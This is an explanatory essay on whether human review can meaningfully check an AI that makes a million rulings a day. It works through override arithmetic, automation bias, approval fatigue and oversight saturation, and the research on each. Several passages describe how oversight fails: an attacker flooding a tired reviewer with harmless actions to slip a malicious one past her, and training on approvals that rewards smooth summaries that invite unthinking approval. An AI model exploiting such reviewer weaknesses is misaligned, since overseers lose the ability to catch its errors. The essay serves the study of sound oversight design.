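# Can a human veto check an AI that makes millions of decisions?

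## What a veto over an AI's decisions is

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an automated system and can influence what it does or undo its effects. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide on welfare claims, credit applications and job candidates, and lawmakers have responded to concerns about this by keeping a person in the process. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and override their output. Similarly, many AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, show users an approval prompt, a request for permission before an action takes effect.

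These arrangements depend on a veto, a person's power to stop or reverse a particular decision made by an AI. The reviewer is the person who holds the veto and looks at the decisions. It is much less clear what this power amounts to when an AI makes thousands or millions of decisions a day than when it makes ten.

In an invented online world with shops, clubs and a currency, an AI administrator makes one million rulings a day. It removes messages, suspends accounts and settles refunds. Its error rate is 1%, so it makes 10,000 wrong rulings a day. One of them concerns Tove, a resident who sells hats. A batch turned out faulty, so Tove posted a recall notice and refunded forty buyers in one evening. The AI classified the refunds as fraud and suspended the account. A reviewer opens the case and sees two buttons, one to uphold the suspension and one to reverse it.

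If a reviewer upholds a wrong ruling by the AI, an onlooker learns very little about the reviewer. The reviewer may be careful but have misjudged a hard case, or may approve every ruling whether or not it is right. Since 99 in 100 of the AI's rulings are right, both kinds of reviewer uphold almost all of them, and an onlooker needs a longer record to tell them apart.

Suppose, in the same invented world, that the reviewer checks 1,000 suspensions, of which 10 are wrong. She overturns 6 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the 990 right ones. Her catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong decisions that she overturns, is 60%. Her false veto rate, the share of the AI's right decisions that she overturns, is about 2%. Her override rate, the share of all reviewed decisions that she overturns, rightly or wrongly, is 2.6%. After her review, 4 wrong suspensions still stand and 20 fraudsters are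 trading again, so the number of wrong outcomes has risen from 10 to 24.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, defines meaningful oversight as a person's active involvement that makes the system's decisions better. A formality or a symbolic gesture doesn't count. Under that definition, her review counts as meaningful oversight only if it improved the decisions. On a simple count the decisions came out worse, though a reader who thinks wrongly suspending someone is far worse than letting a fraudster back might judge her differently. The EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, where a related question is whether a decision was "solely automated" because it lacked meaningful human involvement. People also want oversight for reasons that a test by outcomes doesn't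 cover, such as having someone to hold responsible.

### Before, during and after

How much harm a veto can prevent depends heavily on when the reviewer can use it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar in Germany, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists the forms a veto can take: a person may approve each output, monitor the system with the power to intervene, or examine an output after someone contests it.

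In an arrangement often called "human in the loop", a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. If the operator of the invented world holds every suspension until a reviewer approves it, Tove goes on selling hats while the case waits. The EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output has any effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that has one mode in which a person simply confirms a proposed action and another in which the person can also change its details. Requiring approval slows the machine down, because it has to wait for a person.

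Interruption happens while the system runs. The supervisor ("human on the loop") cannot block Tove's suspension in advance, but might notice that suspensions for refund fraud have tripled since noon and switch the rule off, which affects thousands of rulings at once. The difficulty is what the system does once someone stops it. At the German seminar, a working group on self-driving cars considered a remote supervisor in charge of a whole fleet, and asked whether a "safe state" for the vehicle exists and whether anyone can always enforce it. In the group's scenario, the car still made the time-critical decisions. The problem is milder online, where real fraudsters keep trading while suspensions are off.

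Reversal comes after a decision has taken effect, often because the person affected complains. Tove writes in and a reviewer restores the account on the ninth day, but the festival Tove had made the hats for is over. The EDPS gives a more serious example, in which a system picks out people for arrest and search, and officers release the innocent only after arresting them. Reversal on complaint also misses people who don't complain, such as a resident who simply leaves the world.

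### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (the wish to do the job properly). The team drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, but their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test whether reviewers who meet these conditions catch more errors. Still, both the EDPS and the German seminar adopted the framework, and it is easy to translate into things an employer can provide or withhold.

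A reviewer first needs information, because she can't correct an error she can't see. If the screen shows "refund fraud, 40 transactions" and leaves out the recall notice, she will uphold Tove's suspension because she has no reason to overturn it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about coding agents, traces 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything; the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Because these are all reports of problems, they show how approval fails but not how often.

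The time a reviewer needs depends on the question as much as on the number of cases. The EDPS points out that a person can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence. Tove's case is the slower kind. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with the relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and meant to inform interface design, so they show how the work felt but not what share of errors people caught.

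Competence is the ability to recognise a wrong decision. A reviewer who doesn't know that traders in the online world recall faulty goods may read the notice and still miss its point. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they argue, it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to understand the situation and to use her power well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill that supervision requires, and they recommend that reviewers regularly do the work without the AI.

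Authority is the part of a veto that is easiest to put in writing and easiest to lose in practice. The EDPS's definition of an operator requires proper training and enough authority to override the system. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

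Finally, the reviewer must be able to overrule the machine without being penalized for it. The EDPS notes that people hold back because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers at the job centres could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax data against welfare records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, while management set targets for volume. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to justify their decisions may make reviewers more attentive, but if only overrides require a written report, that extra work may lead a reviewer to let stand a decision she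 knows is wrong.

### Automation bias, fatigue and lack of time

A reviewer may have all of this and still uphold Tove's suspension. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or miss what it misses, despite other available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

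The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. For example, the reviewer sees "refund fraud" and presses "uphold" with the recall notice open on the screen. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a real fraudster keeps trading because the reviewer could have checked the account but didn't. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes the same errors in medicine, where a doctor may avoid a suitable drug because of a mistaken alert, or miss a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. A veto offers less protection against errors of omission, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's suspensions has nothing to veto when the AI wrongly leaves an account alone.

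The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds both forms in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, and reports evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability, so no single figure applies to every reviewer. Sterz and colleagues add that the bias becomes especially likely when a system performs well. It is usually sensible for a person to pay less attention to a system that is right 99 times in 100.

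Fatigue and lack of time are different from deference to the AI. Fatigue dulls a reviewer's judgement even when no machine has offered an opinion, and lack of time comes from the job. A reviewer can defer to the AI when rested and unhurried, or distrust it when exhausted. These problems are harder to separate in practice because "approval fatigue", a common term among makers of agents, covers several of them at once. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, in which users grow accustomed to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny.

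Evidence supports treating automation bias as a separate cause of error from haste or tiredness. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites studies in which some people followed wrong advice even after looking at the information that would have exposed it, so more time would not have helped them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about AI advice in pathology, reports that some earlier experiments found people rely on automation more when rushed, while others found they rely on it less. It also describes a way to isolate the bias. The experimenter has a person judge a case unaided, then shows them the machine's answer and counts how often they abandon a right judgement for wrong advice. Haste or tiredness does not so easily explain that switch, because the person had already got the answer right.

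Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers counter automation bias by recording their own view before they see the AI's. They propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks to reduce fatigue, and limits on which actions need a person's approval to reduce overload. These proposals come from a position paper that gathers earlier research, so they are plausible but have not been tested as a package. They also compete for reviewers' time. Recording a view first makes each review longer, and breaks reduce the time available for reviewing, so an employer with a fixed staff who adopts either one gets fewer cases reviewed or less time for each.

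### The claim under test

The claim is that when an AI makes a very large number of decisions, a human veto can work and be authorized by the rules yet barely improve outcomes overall. This happens if reviewers catch almost none of the AI's wrong decisions, counting the ones nobody opened, or if their vetoes of correct decisions cancel out the errors they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, raises a similar concern that oversight of groups of AI agents may be overwhelmed faster than people can intervene.

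A low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber stamps. In the invented world, a perfect reviewer would overturn only 1% of rulings, so near-total agreement with a machine, which auditors have found among Spanish police officers using a risk tool, is only a reason to look closer. Seeded errors provide better evidence. A tester places decisions known to be wrong among real ones to see whether the reviewer notices. Airport security already does this with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. Reviewers who approve seeded errors about as readily as sound decisions are rubber stamps, whatever their official role.

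Mitchell and colleagues propose further signs: review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviews that take no longer when cases become more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to suit the measure, which could include delaying their clicks to look diligent.

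Catch rates that hold up as volume grows would count against the claim, as would a comparison in which a system with reviewers produces clearly fewer wrong outcomes than the same system without them. Langer and colleagues list performance with and without oversight among the things worth measuring. The comparison has to include effects beyond the single case. If Tove's reversal leads the operator to rewrite the refund rule, one veto has spared every later trader who recalls a faulty batch the same error, but a count of overrides would include it only once. Relying on reviewers can also make outcomes worse. The EDPS warns that organisations which rely on people to catch errors may put off proper testing of the system, and more of its decisions may then be wrong before any reviewer sees them.

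## The arithmetic of reviewing a million decisions a day

If people spent 30 seconds reviewing each of the invented online world's one million daily rulings, the work would take 30 million seconds, or about 8,333 hours, a day. That would require about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts. The number of reviewers needed is proportional to the time spent on each case.

| Time per ruling | Hours of review a day | People working eight hours |
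|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,389 | 174 |
| 15 seconds | 4,167 | 521 |
| 30 seconds | 8,333 | 1,042 |
| 2 minutes | 33,333 | 4,167 |
| 10 minutes | 166,667 | 20,833 |

Graders in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran worked at roughly the pace in the 15-second row. Tove's case takes far longer, because the reviewer has to find the recall notice and match it to forty refunds. The table also understates the staff required, because nobody reviews for eight hours without a break and the AI also runs on weekends. If each person reviews for six hours a day, five days a week, 30-second reviews require about 1,940 people.

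If the operator employs 50 reviewers, they open 48,000 rulings a day at 30 seconds each, or 4.8% of the total. Unless the operator sends them a queue with a higher share of errors than average, they will see about 480 of the 10,000 wrong rulings. The other 9,520 stand even if the reviewers never make a mistake. If they opened every ruling, they would have 1.44 seconds for each.

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents act faster and at greater scale than their human overseers can follow. They add that saturation can begin long before a failure gets through, so a month without failures is weak evidence that the reviewers are keeping up. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds it, they say, the operator should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or hire more reviewers. Slowing down helps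 with a short surge, but the fifty reviewers fall behind by 952,000 rulings every day, and after a week the queue holds more than 6.6 million. The operator would have to switch off most of the AI administrator or let most of its rulings stand unread.

### When a veto improves the results

Hiring enough people to cover the review hours doesn't guarantee better outcomes. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of the AI's 10,000 wrong rulings and overturn 5% of its 990,000 right ones (both rates are assumptions, not measurements). They stop 6,000 errors, miss 4,000 and add 49,500 new ones, so wrong outcomes rise from 10,000 to 53,500.

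The general condition is short. Write *e* for the AI error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false veto rate. Without review, the share of wrong outcomes is *e*. With review, it is the errors the reviewers miss plus the right rulings they spoil:

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is smaller than *e* exactly when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Reviewers improve the results only if they stop more errors than they introduce. If the AI errs on 1% of rulings and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, the false veto rate must stay below 0.61%, or about one correct ruling in 165. Even a reviewer who catches every error must keep it below 1.01%. Over a million rulings, a team that catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of correct rulings stops 6,000 errors and adds 4,950, leaving 1,050 fewer errors.

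The condition does not depend on the number of rulings. If the fifty reviewers open 48,000 random rulings with the same 60% and 5% rates, they stop 288 errors and introduce 2,376, so adding reviewers with those rates would multiply the damage. Volume affects the result indirectly, by reducing the time per case and so changing how many errors reviewers notice.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reaches an equivalent condition by comparing accuracies. Handing a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy only if the person is right more often than the AI on those cases. In the paper's environmental case study, the predicted break-even point was a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured one lay between 90% and 95%. After review in the invented world, 94.65% of rulings are right, compared with the AI's 99%.

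So far every wrong outcome has counted the same, but people may reasonably think some are worse than others. If an uncorrected error is *R* times as bad as a wrongful reversal, review does more good than harm when *R* × 6,000 is more than 49,500, which means *R* must exceed 8.25. For suspensions, someone should want these reviewers only if they think wrongly suspending an honest trader is more than 8.25 times as bad as letting a fraudster back in. For refunds, either mistake costs somebody about the same sum, so it is hard to see how *R* could reach 8.25.

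Reviewers' time costs something too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. Let *q* be the probability that the machine is right, *r* the probability of an error after review, *k* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Review then has the lower expected loss if and only if

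*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

In a generous case from the invented world, reviewers catch 60% of errors and never overturn a right ruling. Then *q* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.004, so review is worthwhile only if *k*/*L* is below 0.006, meaning that the loss from an error is at least 167 times the cost of a review. If a review takes 30 seconds, that loss must equal at least 83 minutes or so of a reviewer's time. This is plausible when Tove's livelihood is at stake, but much less so for a deleted message about hats.

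*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, counts a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. Checking everything then saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested an AI reviewer (Claude Sonnet 5.5) on AI drafts and gave it the true error rate. In almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near the break-even point. The paper notes that this is not direct evidence about people. But the same arithmetic applies to anyone whose checks and errors take that long, and a person who knows that the AI is wrong only 1% of the time would save time by approving everything unread. Some rubber-stamping may therefore be a sensible response to how an employer weighs checking time against errors, in which case telling reviewers to try harder won't change much.

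### A better AI needs a better reviewer

As the AI improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions they could veto by mistake. In the table, only the AI's accuracy changes, while the catch rate stays at 60% and the false veto rate at 5%.

| AI error rate | Errors stopped | Right rulings overturned | Wrong outcomes without review | Wrong outcomes with review | False veto rate at break-even |
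|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 49,500 | 10,000 | 53,500 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 49,950 | 1,000 | 50,350 | 0.06% |

These reviewers help with the poor AI. With the best one, they would help only if they wrongly overturned fewer than one in 1,600 correct rulings, or if an uncorrected error were more than 83 times as bad as a wrongful reversal. The time they spend per error stopped also grows, from about 8 minutes at an error rate of 10% to nearly 14 hours at 0.1%.

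The better AI still serves the residents better, since they get 1,000 wrong rulings a day instead of 10,000, but the people checking it become less useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a matching result from a model of people who receive an AI's advice. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the person's results. Accepting it freely could even beat a scheme that combined independent human and AI judgements, because the benefit of following the more accurate AI outweighed the occasional error. When the person is more accurate, accepting the AI's advice this readily can make the results worse.

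### Two reviewers with the same override rate

An operator who wants to know whether reviewers are awake will probably look at the override rate, since it needs no knowledge of which rulings were wrong. In the symbols above, it equals

*c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the invented world, two reviewing teams each cover all one million rulings, 10,000 of which are wrong. The first team overturns only the wrong rulings, leaving no wrong outcomes. The second overturns 1% of rulings at random, without reading them. Both have an override rate of 1%, but the second team corrects only about 100 errors and overturns about 9,900 right rulings. Together with the 9,900 or so errors it missed, that makes about 19,800 wrong outcomes, almost twice as many as with no review.

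The override rate depends on both the catch rate and the false veto rate, so an operator couldn't work out both from it, even knowing the AI's exact error rate. A rise in the override rate could mean that reviewers are catching a larger share of errors, that they are vetoing more correct decisions, or that the AI is making more errors.

To separate the two unknowns, the operator needs cases with known answers. Planted errors give an estimate of the catch rate, and rulings known to be right give an estimate of the false veto rate. Reid and colleagues suggest using old cases. Experts first determine the right answers with enough time and resources, and the operator then compares those answers with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. Unlike an override rate, this comparison shows which kinds of error hurried reviewers miss.

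### Skill and the willingness to overrule

Two reviewers can differ in how well they tell wrong rulings from right ones, and in how much evidence they want before they overturn a ruling. Signal detection theory measures these separately. The first is called sensitivity. The second determines the reviewer's response bias, which is a general leaning towards one answer.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight has to reduce risk reliably, which depends on reliably detecting errors. They count unfair outputs as errors too, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score a veto of one as right or wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how an overseer searches for cues that point to a problem and may miss one because of poor training, low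 motivation or wandering attention. In Tove's case the cue is the recall notice. A reviewer who never sees it has low sensitivity for cases of this kind, and telling her to be more sceptical would only make her overturn more suspensions of every kind.

For a person of fixed skill, the catch rate and the false veto rate rise and fall together. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. With a strict threshold, a radiologist might detect 80 of 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 of 100 healthy women. With a more lenient threshold, she might detect 95 cancers but raise a false alarm for 50 healthy women. If a reviewer in the invented world made the same change, she would stop 1,500 more errors a day and overturn 297,000 more correct rulings.

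The same authors give a formula for the best threshold, which for a reviewer of AI rulings comes to

(share of right rulings ÷ share of wrong rulings) × (stakes when the ruling is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

Suppose the stakes, meaning the benefit of deciding correctly plus the harm of deciding incorrectly, are the same whether the AI's ruling is right or wrong. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer should overturn a ruling only when the evidence before her is at least 99 times as likely to appear with a wrong ruling as with a right one. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the evidence must be at least 999 times as likely.

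Suppose the reviewers with the 60% catch rate and the 5% false veto rate keep their skill but move to the threshold that minimizes wrong outcomes. In the simplest signal detection model, where the strength of the evidence follows separate bell curves of equal width for wrong and right rulings, their catch rate drops to about 7% and their false veto rate to about 0.04%. They stop about 710 errors and overturn about 370 right rulings, which reduces wrong outcomes from 10,000 to about 9,670. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a wrongful reversal, the best threshold is lower, and they should catch about 40% of errors and overturn about 1.6% of right rulings. If the two mistakes are equally bad and the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, they would stop about four of the day's 1,000 errors and overturn about two right rulings.

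When wrongly approving and wrongly vetoing a ruling are equally bad, a reviewer using the best threshold approves 99.9% of rulings, including 93% of the wrong ones. Her decisions depend on the evidence, and this version of the claim assumes that nobody is lazy or biased, but removing her would still make little difference to the residents. Better evidence on the screen and a more skilled reviewer would help, whereas moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

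### Unequal cases and shared mistakes

The sums treat all rulings alike, which makes them too pessimistic where errors cluster. Suppose 50,000 of the million rulings are suspensions, 10% of them wrong, and the other 950,000 rulings contain the remaining 5,000 errors. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false veto rate stop 3,000 wrong suspensions and overturn 2,250 right ones, so they help. Among the other rulings they also stop 3,000 errors, but they overturn 47,250 right rulings. The totals are the same as before, yet a veto over suspensions alone would be worth having. According to the paper on financial documents, no single threshold suits fields that differ in consequences, review costs and reviewer skill.

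A second simplification is that every ruling is either right or wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real people, and the set was deliberately weighted toward hard cases. But if reasonable people disagree about what counts as a wrong suspension, some of the 49,500 "false" vetoes are disputes about the rule, and counting them all as damage assumes that every one was a mistake. For cases with an objective answer, such as bank fraud that eventually comes to light, Turan recommends measuring the person and the machine against the truth and using the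 better one.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer has the same 60% chance of noticing every wrong ruling, whatever caused it. In practice, what misleads the AI often misleads the reviewer too. For example, forty refunds in one evening look like fraud to both the AI and a hurried reviewer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a system's recommendation also shifts how much evidence a person considers sufficient. When a system leaves people to weigh the hypotheses themselves, their errors mainly reflect their own threshold for evidence. People using the two kinds of system can score equally well overall and still make different mistakes.

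The operator could have a second person review every veto and let it stand only if both reviewers agree. If their judgements are independent, the combined catch rate is 36% and the combined false veto rate is 0.25%. Together they stop 3,600 errors and overturn 2,475 correct decisions, which turns a harmful veto into a useful one. The second review is also cheap, because it covers only the 55,500 vetoes, which takes about 58 people at 30 seconds per veto. But if the second reviewer reads the same incomplete screen and makes the same mistakes, the rates stay at 60% and 5% and the 58 salaries are wasted. Real pairs of reviewers presumably fall between these two cases, and the scheme works only if their judgements are independent enough.

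### Attention that changes with the work

Constant attention is the least realistic of the assumptions, and the best evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (an effect size of 1.80, where 0.8 counts as large), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the pooled figure is probably too high, and few studies tested target rates below 1%.

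If reviewers of AI rulings behave the same way, both rates in the table of better and worse AIs should fall as the AI improves. Reviewers would miss more errors than the last row implies, and they would overturn fewer correct rulings. The formula from Swets and colleagues gives a shift in the same direction, but people won't necessarily shift by the right amount. The finding also complicates tests that use seeded errors. Adding many of them makes errors more common, so the tester may well measure a higher catch rate than reviewers reach on an ordinary day.

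The pattern could reverse when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and stretched a category to cover borderline items as it became rarer. Judging whether a suspension was fair seems closer to sorting than to searching, and reviewers seldom learn at once whether they judged well. As real errors became rarer, reviewers might start to overturn rulings they would once have let stand, and the false veto rate would rise when it most needed to fall. Pooled results from visual search can't show whether reviewers would do this or follow the original pattern.

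Attention also changes as reviewers tire. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 50, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 72% of the actions let 22% through, even though the software then approved some dangerous ones by itself. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which no real reviewer is, and its measure ignores safe actions that a tired person blocks by mistake.

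If the same curve held in the invented world, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each case would reach its floor after 90 rulings, or 45 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, she would review 960 rulings and catch about 26% of the errors in them. A real reviewer might tire more slowly or recover after lunch, so this figure isn't a sound basis for staffing a review team.

An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In a further simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, fifty harmless actions let the malicious one get past her 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, she caught the malicious action every time until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster in the invented world could try something similar by provoking a few thousand trivial rulings on the evening he wants a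 reviewer to restore his account.

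## Arguments about whether a veto amounts to control

The calculations so far took a reviewer's catch rate as given. Sceptics of human oversight argue that automation itself lowers that rate, and that a veto that seldom works does further harm by reassuring everyone else. Defenders reply that catching errors is only one reason to want a person in charge. Much of the debate comes from power stations, aircraft and weapons, where a few people watch one machine, so parts of it apply poorly to an AI that makes a million decisions a day.

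### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic sceptical argument, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns process plants and flight decks. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. She mostly watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail.

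Taking over requires skills that a supervisor no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again, and she takes over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors. Knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback, and the first supervisors of automated plants had gained theirs by running plants by hand, which their successors would not have done.

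Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring the operator to log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses her idea of an irony as a solution that makes a problem larger instead of removing it.

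These claims about people apply unevenly to the invented online world. The half-hour limit is for watching a display on which almost nothing changes, but a reviewer with a queue reads a new case every 30 seconds. Loss of practice matters more, because a reviewer hired after the AI administrator took over has only seen cases with the AI's verdict attached. A shorter queue would give her more time but would not teach her to settle a refund dispute on her own. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

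Whether the task is impossible depends on what the reviewer knows. If she sees only what the AI saw and judges it less well, neither time nor authority will help her. But in Tove's case, the AI overlooked a piece of evidence, the recall notice. A reviewer who judges the average case less well than the AI can still be useful if she spots some of its mistakes and leaves its other rulings alone. She can't do this with a fraud score that the AI computes from the payment patterns of thousands of accounts. Bainbridge thought that for a person to monitor decisions in that kind of detail, the computer would have to use methods, criteria and a pace that the person could follow, even if this made it less efficient. An AI that kept to that pace could not issue a million rulings a day.

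### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who delegates work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

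They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and many count users' approvals as a sign of success. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary reads smoothly, then even if nobody intends it, training can favour smooth summaries, which make the next plan easier to approve without thought. Suppose the operator of the invented world trains its AI administrator on past rulings and treats every upheld ruling as correct. If a reviewer hastily upholds Tove's suspension, the veto makes the AI worse, because its next version learns that forty refunds in an evening mean fraud.

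Part of the evidence that people lose skill comes from other activities. One early study, for instance, measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent needs the person to authorise actions while it works, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. This is a good reply for coding agents, but it is weaker for a stable task like reviewing suspensions, where reviewers might learn over the years what the AI tends to get wrong if someone tells them how their cases turned out.

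The feedback loop, by contrast, depends on what developers do with approvals. They could prevent it by auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Shorter queues would reduce hasty approvals, but the loop would remain as long as developers rewarded approval itself.

### Reassurance and blame

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and related documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without giving a standard for recognising it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they follow wrong advice and tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. He also argues that the policies make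 faulty algorithms look safe to adopt, since an agency can point to the person who checks them.

Judges and caseworkers already have the power to disagree, but Green argues that they use it badly. Giving them more authority would not answer that objection. Giving them fewer cases might reduce haste, though he cites findings that training can lessen automation bias but not eliminate it. However, one evaluation he cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The evidence he had therefore better supports a presumption against relying on reviewers than a flat claim that they cannot do the job.

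Green also thinks that demanding frequent overrides is self-defeating, because policymakers who distrust an algorithm that much should improve it or stop using it. He sees the same confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts rearrest, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, it needs to be good enough to justify that.

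The reply is effective against the court but less so against vetoes in general. The operator of the invented world may know that 1% of rulings are wrong without knowing which ones or how to prevent them. Someone can overturn a few rulings and leave the rest in force without contradicting the reason for using the AI.

The objection that human review gives false reassurance is about institutions, and Green argues that it would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, say that it would be unjust even if it were accurate, so reviewers who removed every false match would only make it harder to oppose. This version of the objection assumes that nobody should use the system. If the system is acceptable and reviewers catch its errors, the public has good reason to feel reassured.

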